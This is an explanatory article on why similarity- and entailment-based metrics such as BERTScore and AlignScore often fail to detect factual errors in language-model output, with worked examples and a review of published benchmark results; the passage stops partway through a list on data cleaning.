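# Why AlignScore, BERTScore and similar metrics miss factual errors in generated text

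## What the metrics are meant to detect

A hallucination is content in a machine-generated text that is false or that the source document does not support. Language models produce hallucinations in summaries, dialogue and answers to questions, usually in fluent prose that gives no sign of a problem. Checking by hand is slow, so developers use automatic metrics, which are programs that compare a generated text with another text and return a score. Developers treat a low score as a warning of a possible hallucination. Two widely used metrics are BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, and AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

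Suppose a language model has to summarise this passage:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.

The source passage contains a mistake about Curie's chemistry prize, which she won in 1911. Below are four claims (checkable statements) that the model might write.

- "Curie grew up in Warsaw." The source supports this, and it is true.
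- "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912." The source supports this, but it is false.
- "Curie shared the physics prize with her husband." The source is silent on this, but it is true.
- "Curie won the physics prize in 1905." The source contradicts this, and it is false.

### Supported and true

A claim is faithful if it agrees with the source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. The claim about 1912 is faithful but not factual, while the claim about Curie's husband is factual but not faithful. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had used the two terms inconsistently, with some treating the source as the "fact", and recommended keeping them distinct.

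Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave a practical test of whether a source supports a claim. The claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the claim filled in. The test allows for inference. If a source gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first album, it supports a claim about his age at the release, even if it never gives the age. Rashkin and colleagues avoided judging factuality and left the quality of the source to a separate check. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, also avoided judging factuality, because what counts as true of the world depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs.

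This choice creates a limitation that better engineering cannot remove. A metric that takes only a source and a claim as input must return the same score whenever those two texts are the same. The claim here is false, but it would get the same score if Curie really had won the chemistry prize in 1912, because the passage and the claim would read exactly as they do now. No metric of this kind can therefore detect an error that the source contains. It will also penalise a correction. If the language model wrote "1911", a perfect faithfulness metric would flag it.

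Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators assess the one-sentence summaries that each of four systems wrote for 500 BBC articles. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% contained no hallucination. Another 7.8% contained unsupported material but were true in the judgement of all three annotators, which is about one in nine of the summaries with a hallucination. For those systems, "unsupported" was a fair but inexact stand-in for "false". The best system had also been trained beforehand on a large body of general text, and it added more true background than the others, so unsupported material may well be true more often in summaries from later models with more background knowledge.

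### What a metric compares, and how

Some metrics compare the generated text with a reference, a model answer written by a person, and others compare it with the source. Comparing with a reference is a poor way to detect hallucination because a task usually has many good answers. If the reference for the Curie passage read "Curie won two Nobel Prizes", the claim about Warsaw would match it badly despite being supported and true. References can also contain claims that the source doesn't support. Annotators for Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the reference summaries, which journalists had written, so a system that learns to imitate those summaries closely also learns to add unsupported content. The same formula can be used for either comparison. Honovich and colleagues took metrics designed for references and replaced the reference with the source.

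Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. Embedding-similarity metrics such as BERTScore turn words or passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how similar the embeddings are. Entailment metrics use a model that labels a pair of texts as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The score is the probability of entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the claim, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match the claim. Trained consistency models such as AlignScore learn from labelled examples to score directly how well the source supports the claim. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether the source supports the claim.

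Each family of metrics has a known weakness, and Ji and colleagues listed several in 2022. Word-overlap metrics fail when the wording changes. Question-answering metrics inherit the mistakes of the models that write and answer the questions. Entailment models, which are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences, transferred poorly to summaries of whole documents.

### From a score to a detector

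To flag errors with a metric, someone has to pick a threshold, accept the claims that score above it and flag the rest. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, set the threshold at the midpoint of each metric's range, which is 0.5 for most of them. Many earlier studies had tuned a separate threshold for every dataset.

A missed error is a hallucination that the metric does not flag, and a false alarm is a correct text or claim that it does flag. The more common terms, "false positive" and "false negative", can be confusing because papers differ on which class they call positive. In *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), a false positive is a faithful answer that the detector flags. In *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), the positives are the supported claims, so a false positive is a missed error.

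The counts below are invented, for a metric that checks 1,000 claims.

| | Metric accepts | Metric flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 810 | 90 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Unsupported claims | 40 (missed errors) | 60 | 100 |

Suppose a metric checks 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported and 100 are unsupported. It accepts 810 of the supported claims and flags 60 of the unsupported ones, so it classifies 870 claims correctly, or 87%. A program that accepted every claim would classify 90% correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of supported claims that the metric accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The metric's balanced accuracy is (810/900 + 60/100) / 2, or 75%, while the program that accepts everything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

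Two metrics can have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors, and the difference would matter to a hospital or a search engine. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 90 of the 100 unsupported claims but accepts only 540 of the 900 supported ones. Balanced accuracy is again 75%, but missed errors have fallen from 40 to 10 and false alarms have risen from 90 to 360. Godbole and Jia found a similar pair among real metrics, on a set of answers to experts' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B, a smaller model built for the task, had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly reversed.

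AUROC, which requires no threshold, is the probability that a metric scores a random correct text higher than a random faulty one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table's 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims form 90,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the metric ranks 72,000 of them correctly. AUROC measures only ranking, so a developer cannot learn from it where to put the threshold or how many errors a given threshold will miss.

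### How researchers came to test the metrics

At first, researchers mostly tested whether a metric's scores rose and fell with human ratings. Maynez and colleagues did this in 2020 using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. An entailment model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the simplest form of ROUGE and 0.19 for BERTScore. Every metric correlated less with judgements of factuality, as one would expect of metrics that have no access to the facts. The correlation fell to 0.26 for entailment and 0.12 for BERTScore.

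Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, asked for more than correlation. They set five conditions for a metric of factual consistency:

- boundedness: scores lie between those of a clearly bad and a clearly good summary
- sensitivity: the score falls as errors accumulate
- robustness: it does so for every common type of error
- generality: the other conditions hold across different kinds of text
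- human correlation: the scores agree with people's judgements

The test of these conditions used human-written summaries of BBC articles, longer news stories and dialogues, with one, two or three errors inserted into each. The altered summaries were then compared with the source, and an unrelated summary supplied the lower bound. On the BBC summaries, two forms of ROUGE rose as errors other than wrong names and entities accumulated. BERTScore fell, which counts as sensitivity, but only slightly. Three wrong entities lowered it from 83.76 to 83.21, about a seventh of the drop to 80.08 for an unrelated summary. On summaries containing models' own errors, which were a harder test, BERTScore correlated weakly with human labels for BBC articles (0.17 in the right direction) and hardly at all for dialogues.

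By 2022 the more practical question was whether a metric can pick out the individual texts that contain an error. Correlations that rank whole systems do not show this. Honovich and colleagues therefore took 11 datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase, converted their annotations to yes-or-no labels for whether each text was consistent with its source, and compared 12 metrics by AUROC. On the nine datasets that allowed a fair comparison, a large entailment model averaged 0.815, the best question-answering metric 0.807, BERTScore 0.714 and simple word overlap 0.638.

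Some of the metrics' recorded failures are annotators' mistakes. When Honovich and colleagues reread 80 texts on which the three best metrics had all failed, they found wrong labels in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 texts. A flawless metric would therefore not get a perfect score on such data. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also reported ambiguous and mislabelled examples in later benchmarks.

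In 2024, *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which shifted testing to the output of newer language models. It combines 10 existing datasets. Each entry has one or more source documents, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, from chatbot and search engine answers, and, in one dataset, from Wikipedia. Partly supported claims count as unsupported, as do contradicted claims, which are rare. The compilers left out datasets of errors deliberately generated with a model, because they wanted the kinds of mistakes models make unprompted.

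The share of unsupported claims in the original test sets ranges from 10% to 77%, so the benchmark reports balanced accuracy. The best system in the 2024 paper, GPT-4, averaged 75.3%. The maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. As of December 2024, lytang's *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face lists about 59,700 rows. The collection measures only faithfulness. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* excludes the question of whether a model answers correctly from memory, with no document to check against.

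### Two senses of "guarantee"

None of these averages guarantees anything about the next text. A developer who wants a guarantee may want a detector that catches every error. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised version of such a detector in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setup, the detector receives true statements one after another and can check whether the language model is able to produce a given statement. After a finite number of steps, it must settle on the correct answer about whether the language model ever produces a false statement.

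They proved that a detector given only true statements as examples can tell whether a language model hallucinates only if it could also work out, from the same examples, which of the candidate sets of statements is the true one. For most collections of candidates it cannot, because a statement missing from the examples may be false or may just not have appeared yet. With labelled false statements as well as true ones, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Even then, the detector is only right eventually, with no limit on how long that takes, and it judges the language model as a whole rather than any single claim. The result also applies more to factuality than to faithfulness, since a faithfulness metric checks text against a given source.

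In the other, weaker sense, the detector may miss some errors, but only up to a stated share. Sinha writes the allowed share as α and requires the detector to flag a hallucinated answer with probability at least 1 − α, so α = 0.05 means catching at least 95% of hallucinations on average. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) likewise sets a minimum for the share caught. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) limits false alarms instead. Neither kind of limit restricts the other type of error, so a detector could meet the first by flagging every text and the second by flagging none.

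## How BERTScore compares words, and why a wrong fact can score high

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to fix a problem with word-overlap metrics. If a reference translation reads "people like foreign cars", the overlap metrics BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the bad translation repeats more of the reference's words. BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity, so it can give credit for "imported" where the reference has "foreign", but also for a wrong year, such as "1905" where the reference has "1903".

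### From tokens to a score

A program called a tokenizer first splits the generated text and the reference into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into an embedding. The model computes each embedding from the whole sentence, so "cell" gets different numbers in a sentence about prisons and in one about biology. For two embeddings a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

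cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Several tokens may share one partner. Call the reference tokens x₁ to xₖ, the generated tokens y₁ to yₘ, and the similarity of a pair s(xᵢ, yⱼ). The three scores are:

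- Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Curie won in 1903" and the generated text is just "Curie won". With invented similarities, the comparison might look like this:

| Reference token | "Curie" (generated) | "won" (generated) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| won | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
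| in | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1903 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Recall is the average of the last column, 0.73. Precision is the average of the best value in each generated token's column, (0.98 + 0.97) / 2, or 0.975. F1 is 0.84. An omission therefore lowers recall, and an invented detail lowers precision if its tokens have no close match in the reference. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use.

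### Rarity weights and rescaling

The plain formulas give "the" as much weight as "1903". An optional setting weights each token by its rarity. If n of the M reference sentences in a test set contain a token, its weight is −log(n/M). A token in every reference gets a weight of 0, and a token in one reference out of 1,000 gets 6.9 (with natural logarithms). Recall then becomes a weighted average:

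R = Σᵢ weight(xᵢ) maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ) / Σᵢ weight(xᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues found that the weights sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes not at all, and they left the weights out of most of their experiments.

Another option deals with the narrow range of the scores. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences with other random sentences, took the average score as a baseline b, and rescaled:

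rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With a baseline of 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Rescaled scores are easier to read, but the ranking of texts stays the same, so AUROC does not change. A developer who switches to rescaled scores has to rescale the threshold too, and the metric will then make the same errors as before.

### A wrong year against a correct paraphrase

The similarities in this example are illustrative, not measured. The reference is "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year 1903", which has 12 tokens if each word counts as one. A language model writes the same sentence but with "1905". Eleven tokens have a similarity of 0.99 with their counterparts, just short of 1 because the new year slightly changes the context of every other word. The similarity between "1905" and "1903" is 0.90. The average is (11 × 0.99 + 0.90) / 12, or 0.9825.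 Precision, recall and F1 all equal this average because the two sentences are equally long and the pairs are the same in both directions.

Another model generates "The physics Nobel of 1903 went to Marie Curie". This is correct, but its words match those in the reference less closely, with an average similarity of 0.93. The false sentence scores higher, so any threshold that accepts the true sentence also accepts the false one.

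The false sentence would outscore the paraphrase even if these numbers were somewhat different. It would score below the paraphrase's 0.93 only if the similarity of "1903" and "1905" fell below 0.27. Rarity weights would reverse the order only if the year weighed more than twice as much as the other eleven words together, assuming the paraphrase stayed at 0.93. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 gives the false sentence 0.91 and the paraphrase 0.65, which widens the gap without changing the order. A wrong year also affects the score less in a longer text. Matching at 0.90 instead of 0.99 lowers the score by 0.0075 in the 12-token sentence, but by only 0.00075 in a 120-token summary.

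### Numbers with similar embeddings

BERTScore can be high even when a number is wrong. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of financial text, reports a score of 0.97 between a sentence giving a 2% rise in revenue and one giving a 20% rise. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.9764 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.9639 against the same sentence with 3.56%, even though 3.56% is much closer to 4%.

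The tokenizer partly explains this. It splits "3.56" into three tokens, which BERTScore has to match against a sentence that has the single token "4" instead. In the other pair, "4" and "40" are one token each and appear in the same position in otherwise identical sentences. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the model treats "4" and "40" as similar because they share a digit. That seems less likely, because the two are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, and the identical surroundings are probably enough to explain the similarity.

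In a larger test, Huang and colleagues altered numbers in sentences from company filings, news and social media. They checked whether BERTScore gave a higher score to the version whose number was closest to the original than to the version whose number was furthest from it. It did in 92% of cases when they changed the numbers at random, and in 83% when they used rules such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. So BERTScore responds to the size of a numerical error when it compares versions of the same sentence.

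BERTScore did much worse when comparing different sentences. The sentence with the smaller numerical change got the higher score in only 67% of the random cases and 48% of the rule-based ones. Guessing would give 50%. A version of BERT trained further on financial documents did no better. These comparisons matter more for detecting hallucinations, since a detector applies one threshold to many different sentences. But the test is somewhat unfair to BERTScore because it measures change as an absolute difference. Changing 1,000,000 by 100 counts as a larger change than changing 2 by 50, though most readers would consider the second change larger.

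### Similarity without entailment

BERTScore does not check whether one statement follows from another. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gives the example of a reference that reads "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" and a translation that reads "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". Almost every word in one has a closely related word in the other, yet the translation gets the number, the nationality, the harm and the place wrong.

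Chen and Eger built a test with the same structure as the Curie example. Each item has an original text, a paraphrase, and a near-copy with an error, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or an added "not". One original says that trade has grown to more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase spells out "one hundred billion dollars", and the near-copy says "$814 billion". A good metric should score the paraphrase higher. BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE all performed at or below chance, and a metric that performs below chance tends to score the error higher.

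Chen and Eger also describe a 2022 study of translation errors that appears to conflict with their result. In it, Karpinska and colleagues found that metrics like BERTScore generally preferred the correct text more than 95% of the time. Chen and Eger attribute the difference to the choice of comparisons, since their own test deliberately compares a text containing a small error with a correct text that is worded very differently. The two results are compatible. In the Curie example, the wrong year lowers the score, but by less than a correct change of wording does.

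BERTScore is also less reliable when two sentences use the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues tested it on 667 examples from PAWS, a dataset that mixes true paraphrases with sentences whose words have been rearranged to change the meaning. BERTScore's AUROC was 0.685, or 0.693 with rarity weights, compared with 0.761 and 0.777 on ordinary pairs of questions. On PAWS, it therefore ranked a non-paraphrase above a true paraphrase in almost a third of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues present the PAWS result as a strength, and BERTScore did beat BLEU (0.527) and ROUGE (0.536). A BERT model trained on PAWS examples reached 0.831, so the sentences contain usable evidence that BERTScore's matching does not extract.

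The same kind of error can occur with the Curie passage, which dates the physics prize to 1903 and the chemistry prize to a later year. The claim "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" contradicts the passage, but each of its words can still be matched to the same word there. Contextual embeddings lower the similarity somewhat because "1903" now appears near "Chemistry".

*MedMeta* (2026) shows the effect on longer text. In this benchmark, six language model configurations wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, both from the correct studies and from studies with negated findings. Mean BERTScore F1 ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with correct evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence. Four of the six scored slightly higher with the negated evidence, though the differences are within the margin of error.

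### Tests on answers to questions

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on short factual answers. Two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions from the datasets NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, with no document to consult. A language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC of three metrics against the judge's labels, averaged over the datasets. The last two columns are for runs in which the models first saw five sample questions and answers.

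| Metric | Llama | Mistral | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

BERTScore scored below ROUGE, the metric it was meant to improve on, in all four columns. This is probably because the whole answer is often one name or number, and comparing embeddings gives a wrong name a good deal of credit, while exact matching gives it none.

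ROUGE also has serious problems, mainly with length. Janiak and colleagues used a form of it that finds the longest sequence of words shared by two texts in the same order, and they flagged answers that scored below 0.3. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813". The correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15 and it is flagged. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the wrong answer "23 episodes" shares one of two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and passes. Mistral's answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold, whether or not they were correct.

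Length can also mislead researchers who use ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong. Janiak and colleagues built a detector that measures only the length of an answer. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.908 with ROUGE labels and 0.644 with the judge's labels. Length does carry some information, since wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt asked for brevity, correct answers averaged 29.5 in length and incorrect ones 65.7. When it asked for detail, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. The paper's main text calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, but an appendix says it is not a direct cause.

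Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. When ROUGE supplied the labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. The other two datasets showed the same trend. As answers get longer, ROUGE's labels probably depend more on length, which several detectors also track.

The repetition test did not cover BERTScore, but BERTScore's formulas suggest it would respond differently. Repeated tokens can all match the same token, so repeating an answer should leave precision and recall almost unchanged. Adding correct detail can lower precision, however. In the *Pride and Prejudice* answer, precision falls because eleven words have no close match in "1813". An AUROC of 0.730 can therefore reflect false alarms on long correct answers as well as missed errors.

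### Human labels

Janiak and colleagues compared the judge and ROUGE with human annotators on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The judge's agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. The researchers deliberately selected cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures do not describe typical answers. The sample must also have included many agreements, although an appendix describes all of it as disagreements. Each method caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. If the two had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and their shares would add up to 100%.

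The descriptions of ROUGE's errors also conflict. The abstract of the preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports very low precision, but a later section says that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations. The published version corrects one of these passages but leaves another that begins "Despite its high precision". The results table, which is the same in both versions, supports the abstract. Annotators judged only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE flagged to be wrong, and ROUGE's main fault on this sample was false alarms.

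In an earlier study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) labelled the answers of five systems by hand and compared those labels with BERTScore's, using a threshold of 0.5 to accept or flag each answer. On questions from Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, BERTScore classified between 67.5% and 76.0% of each system's answers correctly. Simple word matching, which mostly checked whether the reference answer appeared in the generated one, classified 80.3% to 89.7% correctly. In some cases, BERTScore did worse than accepting every answer. People judged 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers correct, so accepting them all would have been right that often, compared with 67.5% for BERTScore.

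BERTScore's mistakes were split about evenly between missed errors and false alarms, whereas word matching rarely missed an error. BERTScore's mistakes may be partly due to Wang and colleagues putting the question in front of both the reference and the generated answer before comparing them. For "where do the greasers live in the outsiders" and the answer "Tulsa, Oklahoma", eight of the ten words then match no matter what the system answers. They also found that extra information in an answer easily swayed the score, and that results on many datasets depended heavily on the threshold.

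### The 28-fold compression

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions followed an expert's reference. On a scale where 0% is complete agreement with the reference, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 80.5%, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. The same two models differed by only 1.2 points on an automatic similarity score.

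The ratio of 28 applies only to that one pair. Across all ten models, the automatic scores span 5.5 points, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 6. The ratio also depends on the units, because rescaling BERTScore or any other similarity score can widen the gaps between scores without improving the metric. The correlation between similarity and human-rated distance from the reference is more informative. It was 0.13 across the 620 combinations of model and question, so answers with higher similarity tended, very weakly, to get worse ratings.

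Even this result provides little evidence about BERTScore or hallucination. The automatic score combined word overlap, length, sentiment, parts of speech and sentence embeddings, which represent a whole passage with one list of numbers, rather than using BERTScore. The ratings measured closeness to a single reference, and Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could be rated badly. Still, the study shows that a similarity score can differ from human judgements even when people are judging closeness to the same reference.

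### What BERTScore can still rank

Defenders of BERTScore can reply that it was never meant to judge a single fact. Zhang and colleagues designed it to compare systems and tested it on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. For German-to-English translation, the correlation between a system's average BERTScore and its average human rating was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. On individual sentences, the rank correlation was 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Better translation systems generally produce text closer to the reference, and averaging over thousands of sentences evens out chance differences in wording that affect how two individual sentences rank. A hallucination detector has to judge one text at a time, so it can't rely on that averaging.

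The reply holds for translation, with some exceptions. For Turkish to English, where only five systems were compared, BERTScore's correlation with human judgements was 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657. The captioning results are a more relevant warning, because an invented object in a caption should lower precision. Across twelve captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with human judgements, but precision had −0.105. Averaging also does not help when systems differ in truth rather than wording, as the nearly identical averages in *MedMeta* show.

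Switching to a metric that tests entailment would have a drawback for ranking translations. Chen and Eger found that their entailment metrics were far more robust to inserted errors than BERTScore and outperformed existing metrics on summaries, but did worse than the standard metrics on ordinary translation benchmarks.

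## How AlignScore learns to judge support

AlignScore replaces BERTScore's fixed formula with a trained model that takes a source and a claim together and outputs the probability that the source supports the claim. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes AlignScore's design in detail and retrains the model on a cleaned version of its training data.

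AlignScore uses a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 355 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). BERTScore embeds the two texts separately, whereas AlignScore processes them together. How it represents "1905" in a claim can therefore depend on "1903" in the source, and training can make such a mismatch lower the score.

The benefit is clear on PAWS, the dataset of sentences with rearranged words. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.983 for AlignScore, while BERTScore had reached 0.685 on a different sample of PAWS. But AlignScore's training data include PAWS examples, so its result shows what a model can learn from relevant examples and doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

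### Seven tasks and three kinds of label

Hand-labelled examples of real hallucinations are scarce, and researchers mostly reserve them for testing. AlignScore's developers therefore trained it on data from seven other language tasks. They turned each item into a labelled pair of texts, with the first serving as the source and the second as the claim. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (Zimin, Shamsutdinova and Andriushchenko, 2025) describes a Russian version built from six of the seven tasks and lists the kind of label for each.

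| Task | What the label records | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither | three-way (two-way in one dataset) |
| Fact verification | whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or does neither | three-way |
| Paraphrase | whether two sentences mean the same | two-way |
| Semantic similarity | how close two sentences are in meaning | graded |
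| Question answering | whether an answer is right, given a passage | two-way |
| Information retrieval | whether a passage answers a search query | two-way |

The seventh task is summarisation. The training data contains 4.7 million examples, with up to 500,000 from each of more than 30 datasets. Training took five days on eight graphics processors.

Each kind of label has its own small output network, or head, on top of the shared RoBERTa model. The two-way and three-way heads output a probability for each label, and the graded head outputs a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce the sum of these penalties:

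- for two-way and three-way labels: −log(probability given to the correct label)
- for graded labels: (predicted grade − human grade)²

At test time, AlignScore uses only the three-way head, whose labels are "aligned", "neutral" and "contradict". The score is the probability of "aligned". For longer texts, AlignScore scores each sentence of the claim against chunks of the source text of about 350 tokens each, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these scores.

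### What the model can learn from mixed data

Not all of the borrowed labels mean "supported". Suppose the source reads "Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911" and the claim reads "Curie won the physics prize in 1903". The source entails the claim, but the pair would be a negative example in a paraphrase dataset because the source contains more information. The sentences "Curie won the physics prize in 1903" and "Curie won the physics prize in 1905" contradict each other, but a person grading their similarity would probably give them a high score.

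Separate heads allow the model to treat these questions differently. But all the heads use the output of the same RoBERTa model, so training on any paraphrase or similarity example also changes the numbers the three-way head uses to compute support. This can help, as it probably does with word order, or it can make the score measure similarity again.

Some of the borrowed data seem to have helped little. Wang and colleagues dropped four datasets that did not improve results, including MS MARCO, which consists of search queries and passages. The Russian version's AUROC also varied widely across tasks, from 0.897 on DocNLI (document-level entailment) to 0.703 on MS MARCO and 0.524 on RACE (multiple-choice questions from school exams). On RACE, the model accepted 99.8% of the right answers, but only a quarter of the answers it accepted were right, the same share it would get by accepting all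 four options for every question.

These figures show that a shared model can learn one task well and another hardly at all, even when it trains on both. They are weak evidence of how well the English model answers exam questions, because they come from the two-way head of a model half the size of AlignScore, trained on about 119,000 examples that were mostly machine translations.

### No evidence and contradiction

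AlignScore's single number does not distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that is silent. With the Curie passage, the three-way head might produce these probabilities (invented for illustration):

| Claim | Aligned | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie shared the physics prize with her husband." | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| "Curie won the physics prize in 1905." | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

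Both claims score 0.04, although the first is true and the second is false. A developer might want to look up the first claim elsewhere and delete the second. The model computes the numbers needed to tell the two claims apart, but the standard score doesn't include them.

For judging faithfulness alone, the loss is small, because both claims are unsupported. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an earlier metric of the same name, which uses an entailment model. Adding the contradiction probability to the entailment probability lowered balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 74.0% with the best entailment model, and raised it by 1.0 and 0.4 points with two weaker ones.

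The distinction matters more when people disagree about what a hallucination is. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares instructions for language-model judges. Under one instruction, any claim that the reference answer does not support is a hallucination, while another requires a contradiction or a specific detail that is verifiably false. The claim about Curie's husband would be a hallucination only under the first. Some newer detectors treat contradiction separately. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, flag a whole response if their model predicts with high confidence that the source contradicts any of the response's claims.

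A score in the middle of the range can also mean that the source supports a claim only in part or by implication. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that many claims in long answers received intermediate AlignScores for this reason when checked against the retrieved documents. On the same data, AlignScore had a calibration error of 0.05, which means that among claims with similar scores, the average score differed from the share that were supported by about five percentage points on average. That is a good result, but it applies to groups of claims from one kind of text.

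### When an invented wrong answer is right

Question-answering data need the most conversion. Suppose a dataset contains the Curie passage, the question "When did Curie win the physics prize?" and the answer "1903". AlignScore's developers used a language model to turn such question-answer pairs into statements, in this case "Curie won the physics prize in 1903", and labelled each statement as aligned with its passage.

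Many question-answering datasets contain only right answers, but training also requires unsupported claims. To create them, the developers blanked out the right answer in the passage and had T5, a language model from Google, answer the question from the remaining text. If the blanked-out answer is "1903", the year Curie won the physics prize, T5 might answer "1905". The statement "Curie won the physics prize in 1905" then correctly gets the label "not aligned".

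But T5 might answer "1903", either because it learned the date in its own training or because the rest of the passage reveals it. The pipeline still treats the answer as wrong, so the training data contain the same passage and true statement twice, once labelled "aligned" and once "not aligned". Wang and colleagues report that many of the invented answers resembled or exactly matched the right ones, though they do not say how many.

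A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose that for every correct label on a true statement there are f false ones, and that the model gives the statement a probability p of being aligned. The training penalty is

−log p − f log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + f). With one false label for every correct one, the best the model can do is 0.5. With one false label for every four correct ones, it is 0.8. In practice, the model learns from millions of other examples too, so the damage to any one score is hard to predict. But false labels of this kind penalise the model for recognising support that is really there.

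### Less data and better labels

Wang and colleagues cleaned the data in several steps:

- They dropped the four datasets that did not improve results.
- They kept only examples with a source shorter than 512 tokens, because cutting a longer source to fit could remove the very sentence that supports the claim.
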